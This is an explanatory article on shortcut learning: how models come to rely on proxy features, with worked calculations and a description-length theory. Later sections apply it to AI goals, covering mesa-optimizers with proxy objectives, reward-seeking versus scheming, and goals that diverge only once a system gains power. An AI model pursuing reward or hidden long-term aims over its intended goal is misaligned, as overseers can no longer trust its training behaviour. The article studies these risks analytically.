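# Which features a trained model relies on: reliability, timing and cost of proxies and intended features

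## Proxy and intended features, and how to compare them

A machine-learning model learns from examples, which usually contain several properties that point to the right answer. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can label them correctly from the animal's shape, the green field behind it, or both. Its designers intended it to use the shape. If it relies on the field instead, it will mislabel a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software.

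The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). They ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for the one taken on an alpine pasture, but "cow" was missing from its top five labels for the two taken by the sea. Three pictures can only illustrate the problem, but they also measured it with pictures from camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier trained on pictures from ten sites mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from nine other sites in the same region.

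The classifier may have learned the scenery of the ten sites, but some of its difficulty probably has another source, perhaps lighting or camera angle. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, the error rates were 8% and 20%, a larger ratio than before. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a similar result for photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings: image models still do worse on the unusual set after the background is masked out. A fall in accuracy under new conditions is therefore a reason to suspect that a model relies on the background, but it is a poor measure of how much.

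A feature is any property of the input that a model's output can depend on. The intended feature is the one the designers want the output to depend on; many papers call it the core feature. A proxy feature, which the literature calls a shortcut or spurious feature, also predicts the right answer in training but can differ from the intended feature on some inputs. Cue is a broader term for any observable property that an animal or machine learner can use to predict an outcome. Training conditions are the mix of inputs the model learned from, and later conditions are the inputs it receives afterwards, in use or in a test.

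Which feature counts as intended depends on the purpose and can't be determined from statistics of the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a proxy if the task is to classify the bird, but it is the intended feature, and the bird is the proxy, if the task is to classify the habitat. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend their time on water) from those that arise in collecting the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. This distinction matters because a correlation in the world will often persist in later conditions, if imperfectly, while there is no reason to expect that of a correlation created by data collection.

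*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a probabilistic definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. This definition is precise but narrow. If shape identifies every cow in the training set, grass adds no information and so does not count as spurious, even though a classifier could still have learned to rely on grass. Steinmann and colleagues allow a spurious correlation to be perfect, which is more useful because a perfect proxy is the hardest kind to detect.

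A proxy may also be present in the data without affecting the model. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, starts with all attributes whose presence changes the probability of a label, then looks for the subset that the trained model relies on.

The same vocabulary applies to systems that act. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes networks that learn to drive by imitation but copy the last action instead of responding to the road. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, extend the idea to goals. One of their examples is an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In a later test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

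### Reliability, availability, cost and timeliness

Reliability is how often a feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call it predictivity. For a feature *z* whose sign indicates one of two labels, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1, they define it as the probability that *y* equals the sign of *z*. Psychologists who study conditioning call it validity. Reliability is a property of the data, so it is the same for every learner.

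Availability is how easily a given learner can extract a feature from its input, regardless of the feature's reliability. It varies between learners. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit had its own link to every pixel, and it learned to tell the shapes apart by position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut.

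Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. The concept risks circularity, because availability cannot explain this extra use if the extra use is the only evidence for it. Availability becomes an explanation when an experimenter independently changes how easy the feature is to extract, for instance by enlarging the part of a picture that shows it, and then observes what the model does.

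Availability matters because reliability alone doesn't fully predict which features a model will rely on. Ngo and colleagues expect that, all else equal, a model is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, though the correlation need not be perfect. But all else is rarely equal, and a less consistent feature may be much easier for the model to use.

A feature's cost can mean three things. The learning cost is the data and training steps a model needs before it can use the feature. The computing cost is the computation needed to extract the feature from each input once the model has learned how. The observing cost is the actions, time or money needed to obtain the input.

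A feature can be easy to compute but hard to learn, or hard to observe but easy to compute. The exclusive-or of two binary digits, which is true when exactly one of them is 1, takes a single operation to compute. But when all four combinations are equally common, neither digit alone carries any information about it, which makes it hard to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network in which a simple linear proxy competes with this feature and eventually suppresses it. A biopsy result is hard to obtain, but it is a single word that any program can process. A photograph of a cow on grass shows both the animal and the grass, so the two are equally easy to observe, and the grass can have an advantage only by being easier to learn or compute.

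Timeliness has two senses. An early cue is one that a learner can use early in an episode or sequence, such as dark clouds before rain. An early-learned feature is one that a model learns early in training, regardless of when it appears in an episode. In the environment with keys and boxes, the key is an early cue because the agent must pick it up before it can open anything, but the agent could have learned to value keys early or late in training. A single photograph has no sequence, so only the order in which a model learns features can vary.

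Learning a proxy before the intended feature may have lasting effects. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how, once a proxy fits most of the examples, the error on those examples flattens out and leaves little signal to push the model towards the intended feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that a popular repair method, Just Train Twice, assumes without theoretical justification that models do learn proxies first.

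### Two cues and the best rule

A simple calculation shows how a learner should use two binary cues if only reliability mattered. Suppose there are two equally common labels. For each label, cue A is right 90% of the time and cue B 80%, and their errors are independent given the label.

| Cue A | Cue B | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
| right | wrong | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
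| wrong | right | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

The cues disagree on 18% + 8% = 26% of cases, and A is right in 18 of every 26 of these, or about 69%. The best rule therefore always follows A and scores 90%. Using B as well cannot improve this score, because A is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. A model that always follows B scores 80%.

The ordering holds even if the cues are not independent, provided that the pattern of errors is the same for both labels. If both cues are right in a share *b* of cases, A alone is right in 90% − *b* and B alone in 80% − *b*. So when the cues disagree, A is right more often than B, whatever *b* is.

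The rule that follows A is a Bayes-optimal classifier. For every input, it chooses the most probable label given everything observable, so no other rule makes fewer errors on average under the same conditions. A model that follows B makes more errors than this rule even on the training data, before any conditions change. Reliability therefore cannot explain why a model follows B, and the explanation has to come from availability, cost or timeliness.

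### When a proxy deserves some weight

The best classifier sometimes uses the less reliable feature too. In the example, cue A gives odds of 9 to 1 and cue B gives odds of 4 to 1. When they agree, the odds multiply to 36 to 1, a probability of 97%, and when they disagree, the odds in favour of A's answer fall to 9 to 4, or 69%. A model that reports probabilities should therefore use both cues, even though its decisions will always match A's.

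Adding a third cue can change the decisions too. Suppose cue C is also right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A is right and both B and C are wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6% of cases, while A is wrong and both B and C are right in 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4%. The best rule now follows the two weaker cues whenever both differ from A, and its accuracy rises to 92.8%.

With graded features, two are enough to produce the same effect. In the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues, each feature is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +μ for one label and −μ for the other. A reliability of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 80% to μ = 0.84. If two features with these reliabilities vary independently within each label, the best classifier adds them with weights in the ratio 1.28 to 0.84 and is about 94% accurate. The proxy helps because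 an intended feature close to zero is weak evidence for either label, and a strongly positive or negative proxy can then determine the prediction.

How much a model should rely on the proxy depends on the correlation between the two features as well as their reliabilities, so it has to be calculated. If the features have a correlation σ within each label, the best weights are proportional to μ<sub>c</sub> − σμ<sub>s</sub> for the intended feature and μ<sub>s</sub> − σμ<sub>c</sub> for the proxy, where c stands for core and s for shortcut. At σ = 0.6, the value in most of the paper's experiments, these expressions equal 0.78 and 0.07. The correlation lowers the proxy's best weight to less than a tenth of the intended feature's, although neither reliability has changed.

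A model that uses a proxy is therefore not necessarily making an error. Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the proxy minus that of the best classifier on the same data, both measured on a common score. A model with no shortcut bias can still mislabel the cow on the beach, because the best classifier is best only for the training mix. In that case the error comes from the data or the objective. Only a positive shortcut bias points to something about the learner.

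Models outside the laboratory seem to benefit from proxies. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled 124 questions about pictures in which a usually helpful cue misleads, as an umbrella in a sunny scene might suggest rain. After they trained one model on synthetic pictures of this kind, its accuracy on misleading cues it had not seen before rose from 35% to 78%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell, a trade-off they put at 14%. They take this as a sign that such models depend on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. This is plausible, though further training on a narrow set of synthetic pictures could also lower other scores for unrelated reasons.

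### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the choice

Developers usually judge a model on a held-out test set by dividing their data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. This guards against memorisation but does little to show which feature the model uses, because features that occur together in the training part also occur together in the test part.

When the proxy and the intended feature are perfectly correlated, the test can't show which one a model uses. Geirhos and colleagues note that at least three rules tell the stars from the moons in their dataset, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three rules give the same answers on every picture from the same distribution as the training set, so testing on more of these pictures would not help.

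When the correlation is high but not perfect, the test has a little power to tell the rules apart. Two rules that give different answers on a share *d* of inputs can differ in accuracy by at most *d*. In the two-cue example, *d* is 26%, and the ten-point gap between the rules is easy to see. If only 1% of cow pictures lack grass and only 1% of other pictures have it, a shape rule and a grass rule can differ by at most one point. In a test set of a thousand pictures, an accuracy near 97% has a standard error of about half a point, so the gap could easily be mistaken for noise.

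Waterbirds, a standard set of 4,795 training images, contains birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, with bird and background matching in 95% of the images. A classifier that used only the background, and read it perfectly, would score 95% on a test set with the same mix. A classifier that used only the bird and identified 94% correctly would score lower, so a developer who chose between the two by ordinary accuracy would pick the wrong one.

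*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but low accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that ordinary training gave 60% accuracy on the minority of pictures in which bird and background don't match. These figures come from different experiments but are consistent, since a classifier that is right on 99% of matching pictures and 60% of mismatched ones averages 97% when mismatches make up a twentieth of the test set. In the 2019 experiments, training accuracy was at least 99.9% even for the worst combination, so the networks had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

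Removing the training examples in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree makes the problem worse and hides it from an ordinary test. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) trained a linear classifier on top of each of two widely used image encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2, which turn a picture into a list of numbers and were left unchanged. The classifier was trained once with 95% of backgrounds matching the bird and once with 100%, then tested on all four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers. With the fully matched training data, accuracy on the worst combination fell from 61.6% to 24.5% with CLIP and from 67.4% to 21.9% with SigLIP 2, where a coin toss would score 50%. A held-out set drawn like the fully matched training data would contain no mismatched pictures, so it could not have revealed the fall.

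## Theory: when a simpler feature is the cheaper explanation of the data

A model that follows the less reliable of two features makes more errors on its training data than it needs to. This is easier to explain if training favours simple models as well as reducing errors, because the model may then learn a simple proxy instead of a more accurate but more complex rule. AI safety researchers have argued this informally about the goals of AI systems, and a recent theory quantifies the trade-off for classifiers.

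### Simple goals and fast goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider models that search through possible actions or plans and select among them according to an internal objective. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer and ask whether its objective will match the one that training rewards. In their example, an agent is trained to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. In the training mazes, every door is red and nothing else is. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward, and the two objectives diverge only in a maze with a blue door or a red object that isn't a door.

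The agent might end up with the red objective because training scores only a model's behaviour, and here two objectives produce the same behaviour. Which one the model learns depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that score equally well. If the bias favours objectives that are simple to describe or quick to compute, and some proxy is simpler or quicker than the intended objective, training will tend to produce the proxy. This argument applies only if the model has an internal objective, which, according to the paper, is to be expected mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

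Simplicity, measured by description length, is different from speed, measured by running time. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down, and running time is the number of steps needed to compute an answer. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger contrasts a search procedure with a lookup table that lists the right action for every situation. The search procedure is short but has to work through the options every time, whereas the table is enormous but gives its answer almost at once. Goals can differ in the same way. "Checkmate the opponent" is short, but finding the moves that achieve it takes a long search. A table of piece values and positional bonuses is longer but much quicker to apply.

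The argument from description length rests partly on counting. If a hundred objectives fit the training environment equally well, one is intended and ninety-nine are proxies, so it would be surprising if the intended one were the shortest. Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several proxies will be less complex than any objective that matches the intended one everywhere. The counting argument assumes that the intended objective is a random draw from the hundred, whereas people tend to set goals that they can state briefly. But a goal that is brief in English may be long in the weights of a network that receives only pixels. For example, redness is close to a single colour channel, while a door is a shape that changes with angle and distance.

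The argument from running time is that a proxy can save the model computation. Inferring which actions serve the intended objective may take a lot of computation on every run. Training can do some of it in advance by building in a proxy that usually serves the objective, which leaves the model more computation for planning. (The paper's example is evolution, which left humans caring about food and pain rather than about spreading their genes.) When computation is limited, an imperfect proxy may therefore earn more reward in training than the intended objective would. If developers penalise running time, training can favour a fast proxy even if it would have scored lower than the intended objective without the penalty.

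Pressure for short descriptions and pressure for speed both favour proxies, but they have opposite effects on whether a model searches at all. Pressure for short descriptions favours search, because a short procedure can replace a long table, while pressure for speed favours tables and rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword" because it makes inner search less likely but makes a proxy objective more likely in any model that still searches. In the interview, Hubinger agrees that developers will probably keep selecting for simplicity but not very hard for speed. If so, the argument from description length matters more than the argument from speed.

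This half of the argument was also the hardest to check. The 2019 paper offers theoretical considerations and no experiments, and Hubinger concedes in the interview that there are no really good measures of simplicity for neural networks. The paper also doesn't specify how much loss of training performance a given gain in simplicity can offset, so the claim that a proxy can win "even at some loss of performance" is compatible with a large loss or a negligible one.

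### The cost of a feature in bits

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's complexity and its prediction errors in the same unit, bits. It starts from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best explanation of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of pictures, and the sender has to transmit the labels. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts labels from pictures, then use its predictions to encode the labels compactly. A label to which the model gave probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. If there are two possible labels and the model was 90% confident in one of them, encoding the correct label takes 0.15 bits when the model was right and 3.3 bits when it was wrong.

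The expected total cost of a model, leaving out a part that is the same for all models, is

L + N × D

where L is the description length of the model in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D is the excess bits per example. D measures how many more bits an average label costs under this model than it would cost someone who knew the true probabilities. The part left out is the cost of randomness in the labels themselves, which no model can avoid.

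L is a fixed price, while the second term grows with every example. On a small dataset the model with the lowest L wins, and on a large enough one the model with the lowest D does. To find where a learner that minimises the total would switch from the proxy to the intended feature, set the two costs equal:

L<sub>proxy</sub> + N × D<sub>proxy</sub> = L<sub>intended</sub> + N × D<sub>intended</sub>

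and solve for N:

N\* = (L<sub>intended</sub> − L<sub>proxy</sub>) / (D<sub>proxy</sub> − D<sub>intended</sub>)

The numerator is the extra description length of the intended feature, and the denominator is the description length it saves on each example. The formula applies when the intended feature takes longer to describe than the proxy but predicts better.

The denominator depends on how reliable the features are. In the previous section, one cue was right 90% of the time and the other 80%. A model that reports calibrated probabilities needs 0.47 bits per label if it uses only the better cue and 0.72 if it uses only the weaker one, so the better cue saves about 0.25 bits per example. If the better cue takes 2,500 more bits to describe, a learner that minimises the total number of bits will use the weaker cue until it has almost 10,000 examples. This is one way a learner can come to rely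 on the less reliable feature without miscalculating.

### A window for the intended feature

More data doesn't always favour the intended feature, because another solution may fit the data even more accurately. A classifier of camera-trap pictures could learn to recognise each site and remember which animals frequent it, which would help with blurred pictures from those sites but not with pictures from elsewhere. For example, a proxy might take 500 bits to describe and add 0.30 excess bits per example, while the intended feature takes 3,000 bits and adds 0.05, and a solution that also uses complex cues specific to the training setting takes 8,000 bits and adds none.

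| Training examples | Proxy | Intended feature | With complex cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **800** | 3,050 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | **3,500** | **3,500** | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | 9,500 | **4,500** | 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,500 | **8,000** | **8,000** |
| 300,000 | 90,500 | 18,000 | **8,000** |

Each entry is the total number of bits, with the lowest in bold. The intended feature has the lowest total only between 2,500 / 0.25 = 10,000 examples, where it replaces the proxy, and 5,000 / 0.05 = 100,000 examples, where the complex cues replace it.

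The window of dataset sizes in which the learner uses the intended feature can also be empty. At 25,000 examples, the proxy and the complex solution both have a total description length of 8,000 bits. If the intended feature took more than 6,750 bits to describe instead of 3,000, its total would exceed 8,000 bits at that point, and the learner would switch directly from the proxy to the complex solution. A more reliable proxy has a similar effect. With 0.06 excess bits per example instead of 0.30, the proxy would have the shortest total description up to 125,000 examples, and the learner would then switch directly to the complex solution.

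Developers can make the window start at a smaller dataset size by making the proxy less reliable, for instance by collecting data in more varied settings. If the excess bits per example from using the proxy rise from 0.30 to 0.55, the first switch comes at 5,000 examples. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on broad data reduces the bits needed to describe complex features, because the model has already learned part of them. If pretraining cut the intended feature's description from 3,000 bits to 1,000, the first switch would come at 2,000 examples. But pretraining may shorten the descriptions of the complex cues as well. If those also fell from 8,000 bits to 4,000, the upper end of the window would move down from 100,000 examples to 60,000.

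### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, where a network had to decide whether the digit was at least 5. Each picture belonged to one of two environments. In one environment, they coloured digits below 5 green and the rest red, and in the other they reversed the colours. In some experiments they also wrote a watermark into the rightmost column of pixels. The watermark was a pattern of 32 black or white dots, taken from a bank used only for the picture's environment.

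In one scenario, the simple proxy was colour and the intended feature was the digit's shape. A quarter of the pictures came from the second environment, so a model that used the majority's colour code was right 75% of the time. Shape always gave the right answer, and there was no informative watermark. The theory implies that a network will rely on colour when data are scarce and on shape when they are plentiful.

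In the other scenario, the alternative to the intended feature was more complex. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The experimenters also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. Each environment had 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 could identify the environment and then use colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones, but it would fail in a new environment with new watermarks. The theory implies that shape will dominate at intermediate dataset sizes, until there are enough data for the improved accuracy to outweigh the added complexity of memorising the watermarks.

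To make predictions from the formula, they needed the description length of each feature. No one can compute the shortest possible description of a network, so they estimated it from how fast a network learns the feature, a method called prequential coding. For each feature, they shuffled everything else in the pictures so that only this feature could help predict the label, and trained networks on ever larger samples. At each size they recorded how many bits the next labels took to encode, and they added up the excess over the final level. If each of the first 1,000 labels takes half a bit more than a label does at the end, and later labels take no more, the feature's description length is 500 bits. In terms of the sender and receiver, a receiver who trains the same network on the labels received so far ends up with the finished model, and the excess bits are the number it took to transmit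 that model.

They then trained fresh networks on the full pictures at many dataset sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. The observed switch point was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. They also lay close to the line on which the two are equal, which rules out a large constant scaling error that the correlation would not detect. As the formula requires, noisier colours made networks stop relying on colour sooner, noisier labels made them stop relying on shape sooner, and larger banks of watermarks delayed the move to watermarks. (The caption of one figure reverses this last effect.) In the second scenario, reliance on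 shape rose and then fell as the data grew, so the predicted window also appeared in real networks.

The experimenters measured L for each feature by training the same kind of network whose behaviour they wanted to predict. L is therefore a learning cost, in the previous section's sense, and would differ for another architecture, so the result doesn't show that networks favour features that are simple in some absolute sense. The prediction could still have failed, because they measured L for each feature in isolation and then predicted what would happen when features competed. A network might, for example, have kept relying on whichever feature it learned first, however much data it received.

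The theory is less exact near a switch between features. It compares models that each use one feature, so its ideal learner drops the old feature at once, while the networks shifted gradually and used both for a time. Marty and colleagues name this single-feature comparison as the main limitation, since most real tasks have several partly reliable features that a good classifier would combine. Their networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, because the method requires training a new network for every point on the learning curve. Nobody has yet measured description lengths this way for competing features in a large language model, so for such models the formula can give the direction of an effect but not its size.

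### Which proxies more data can dislodge

Applied to goals, the formula limits how much worse a simpler proxy can perform in training and still be the shorter explanation of the data. The extra bits it needs per example, compared with the intended objective, must be fewer than the difference in description length divided by N, the number of examples. With a difference of 2,500 bits, this allows a quarter of a bit per example after 10,000 examples but only 0.0025 bits after a million, because the proxy's simplicity saves bits only once while its errors keep adding them. A proxy that survives long training should therefore be one that almost never performs worse than the intended objective in training.

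How rare can its failures be? Suppose that the intended feature is always right and costs 2,500 bits more to describe than the proxy.

| Share of examples on which the proxy fails | Excess bits per example | Examples needed for the switch | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | 8,700 | 440 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 31,000 | 310 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 219,000 | 220 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

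As a proxy fails less often, the number of training examples needed to dislodge it rises steeply, but the number of failures needed among them stays in the hundreds. Whether a model stops relying on a proxy depends mostly on how many examples contradict it, and more data help by supplying more of them. If the data contain no such examples, adding more of the same data changes nothing, as with the maze agent when every door is red.

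The excess bits in this table are also roughly the number needed to list the exceptions. A network that follows the proxy and memorises the exceptions therefore has about the same total description length as one that follows the proxy and gets them wrong. This may partly explain why networks trained on Waterbirds could fit nearly all of the mismatched training pictures without learning a rule that worked on new ones. With 4,795 pictures and 5% exceptions, listing the exceptions to the background rule takes about 1,400 bits. If a rule based on the bird's shape takes over 1,400 bits more to describe than one based on the background, using the background and listing the exceptions gives the shorter description.

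Developers can also create the contradicting cases on purpose. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), an online version of one chapter of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, considers adversarial training, which exposes a model to situations chosen to make it fail. For each objective that is easier to reach than the intended one, the training would have to include a situation in which the two disagree. If shorter objectives are easier to reach and only length in bits matters, the number of easier objectives grows exponentially with the length of the intended one. For an intended objective of 20 bits, there are about a million shorter objectives.

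This overstates the difficulty, because one situation can rule out many rivals at once. A maze with a blue door counts against every objective that requires redness, and if each new situation eliminated half of the remaining rivals, 20 situations would reduce a million rivals to about one. The hardest rivals to rule out are those that would be exposed only by situations nobody thinks of or nobody can build. A goal that diverges from the intended one only when the system has far more power than it ever had in training may be one of these.

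If a proxy never fails in training, only simplicity matters. According to the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post on learning by imitation, if training arrives at the single most probable model given the data, an unintended model wins whenever it is indistinguishable from the intended one in training and had a higher prior probability. When the prior is based on description length, each bit saved doubles the prior probability, so a proxy that is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as probable as the intended feature. Longer training on the same data would not help. Hubinger suggests in the AXRP interview that continuing to train after a model fits its data perfectly gives simplicity more influence, since training can then move from the first solution it found to a simpler one that fits equally well.

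### Does training leave room for an imperfect proxy?

One objection to the claim that a learned goal may be a proxy "even at some loss" is that pursuing the goal must earn close to the maximum reward on the training set, because otherwise training would have moved on to other parameters. Many proxies still meet this condition. If a person rewards a system whenever its actions make them smile, smiles and presses of the reward button are both compact goals that correlate almost perfectly with reward, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

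Hubinger answers in the same interview that training rarely goes that far. If a model made no errors on its training data, an unintended goal could persist only because the data didn't distinguish it from the intended one. But developers often train on data too complex to fit completely and stop long before the error reaches zero. The inductive biases can then outweigh part of the data, and training may produce a model with a simple proxy that fits the data less well than a more complicated model would. The simpler model may even do better on new data of the same kind, which is why developers stop early. One of the paper's authors likewise says in the discussion of the imitation-learning post that a model might pursue a proxy that is simpler, faster or easier to find, even though the proxy gives suboptimal training performance.

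Both sides accept that simplicity counts, but they disagree about whether real training runs end before or after N\*. For a proxy that fails often, the reply seems stronger, because a few hundred contradicting cases are not many in a large training run. For one that fails once in a hundred thousand cases, Hubinger's answer is more plausible, because with the same difference of 2,500 bits, the switch would need about 14 million examples.

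A small network trained to imitate a larger one's outputs is often more accurate than the same small network trained directly on the labels. This is independent evidence that direct training can miss the best performance a network could reach, and it weakens the premise that trained values must be nearly optimal. It doesn't show that the shortfall favours simple proxies, though, because gradient descent, the usual training method, may miss a better solution for reasons unrelated to that solution's length.

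The formula also fits classification better than it fits learning from reward. A classifier's errors can be measured in bits, the same unit as its description length, but an agent's errors are measured in lost reward, and no one has established how to convert reward into bits of simplicity. The agent's behaviour also affects which examples it receives. An agent that always heads for red objects will rarely reach a blue door, so the number of contradicting cases may stay small however long training lasts.

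### Reward itself as a simple proxy

The training signal itself is an obvious candidate for a goal that is simple and gives nearly perfect performance in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a system could come to seek high reward in the current training episode, strong reinforcement of each single action, or its own selection for deployment. Each of these is a single goal that applies in every training context. A system that pursues it performs nearly as well as possible and needs no further reason to pursue it.

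The essay contrasts reward-seeking with scheming, in which a system performs well only because it expects this to serve some long-term aim. A schemer needs additional reasoning to connect that aim to good performance, and this reasoning might disappear if training never uses it. A third possibility is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce equally good behaviour. Since all three fit the training signal about equally well, Redwood Research concludes that what it calls implicit priors determine which of them emerges, if any. These priors include the kind of simplicity bias discussed here. Redwood Research regards reward-seeking as plausible but far from certain.

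Unlike the red doors, a reward-like goal can fit the training data better than the intended goal does. Real training signals contain mistakes, such as a faulty test that passes a wrong program or a rater who prefers a confident error. A system that pursues the intended goal will lose reward on these cases, while one that pursues reward will not. The intended goal is then like the digit's shape when 15% of the labels were wrong, and reward-seeking is like the watermarks, which were the more accurate solution. More data of the same quality would favour reward-seeking. If a model can learn to predict mistakes that affect 2% of the labels, it saves about 0.14 bits per example, which would offset 5,000 additional bits of description after about 35,000 examples. The remedy is to correct the signal, or to change the training so that the intended goal earns full reward too. Redwood Research mentions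 inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the otherwise unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so that a well-behaved model can also earn the reward.

How simple reward is to describe depends on the model. A maze agent that receives only pixels has no concept of its training process, and "reach something red" is surely a shorter description for it than "do what the reward function scores highly". A language model trained on a lot of text about machine learning may already have the concept. If so, Marty and colleagues' reasoning about pretraining implies that the description only has to add the connection between that concept and the model's choices. The same is true of many intended goals, such as honesty, which also appear throughout its training data. Pretraining therefore shortens the descriptions of both reward and these intended goals, but nobody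 has measured by how much.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues against the assumption that systems trained by reward end up pursuing it. The essay covers methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly in response to reward, without building a model of the environment. It counts an agent as a reward optimizer only if the agent reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Earning a lot of reward is not enough, because an agent with many separate habits, each useful in its own context, could earn as much. Behaviour in ordinary training therefore can't show whether an agent meets this definition, and a test is needed in which reward and task completion conflict.

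A neural network that computes its output in a single pass through a fixed number of layers may need fewer layers and weights for a collection of habits than for one goal and a general method of pursuing it. The network cannot loop within the pass, so each step of a search needs its own layers and weights. The usual objection that habits take more bits to describe is therefore less persuasive for such a network than for a computer program, where a few lines can repeat a search step thousands of times. Which goal or feature counts as simple depends on what a particular network can represent and on how training changes its weights.

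## Theory: how gradient descent favours features that are easy to extract

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss (the measure of error) fastest. If a feature has a large signal, a small change in its weight has a large effect on the output, so the feature tends to improve predictions early in training. Whether this early advantage lasts depends on the model, the data and the loss, and in a simple linear model it disappears.

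### An early lead that disappears

Suppose a label *y* and two cues each take the value +1 or −1. The strong cue is right 90% of the time and the weak cue 70%, and their errors are independent given the label. A linear model predicts *ŷ*, the sum of each cue times its weight. After each example, the delta rule changes every weight *w* according to the error and the value *x* of its cue:

Δw = η × x × (y − ŷ)

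The constant η sets the size of the steps. (The Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning uses the same idea.)

The average product of cue and label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the strong cue and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the weak one, and the average product of the two cues is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The weights stop changing, on average, when

w<sub>strong</sub> + 0.32 × w<sub>weak</sub> = 0.8

0.32 × w<sub>strong</sub> + w<sub>weak</sub> = 0.4

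which gives weights of about 0.75 and 0.16. These are the least-squares weights, the ones with the smallest average squared error. By itself the weak cue would get a weight of 0.40. It ends with less because the strong cue already accounts for much of what it predicts.

If the weak cue's signal is four times as large, with values of +4 and −4, the rule changes the cue's weight by four times as much, and each change has four times the effect on the output. The cue's contribution therefore grows 16 times as fast. With η = 0.001 and weights that start at zero, the average contributions develop as follows (the weak cue's weight is multiplied by four to make the two comparable).

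| Examples seen | Strong cue | Enlarged weak cue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 220 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 585 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The weak cue's contribution rises towards 0.40 but peaks at 0.35, then falls as the model comes to rely on the strong cue. For about the first 585 examples, the model follows the weak cue whenever the two disagree and is right 70% of the time. After that, it follows the strong cue and is right 90% of the time.

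In this model, making a cue more available by enlarging it changes how each cue's contribution develops during training but not its final value, because a smaller weight can exactly offset a larger signal. This holds only if training lasts long enough and nothing in the training procedure favours small weights. If something does, the enlarged cue has a lasting advantage, because it needs less weight for the same effect.

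### What a very wide network learns first

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse, but very wide ones have so many weights that each needs to change only slightly to fit the data, and the output depends almost linearly on such small changes. Theorists can then describe training with the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

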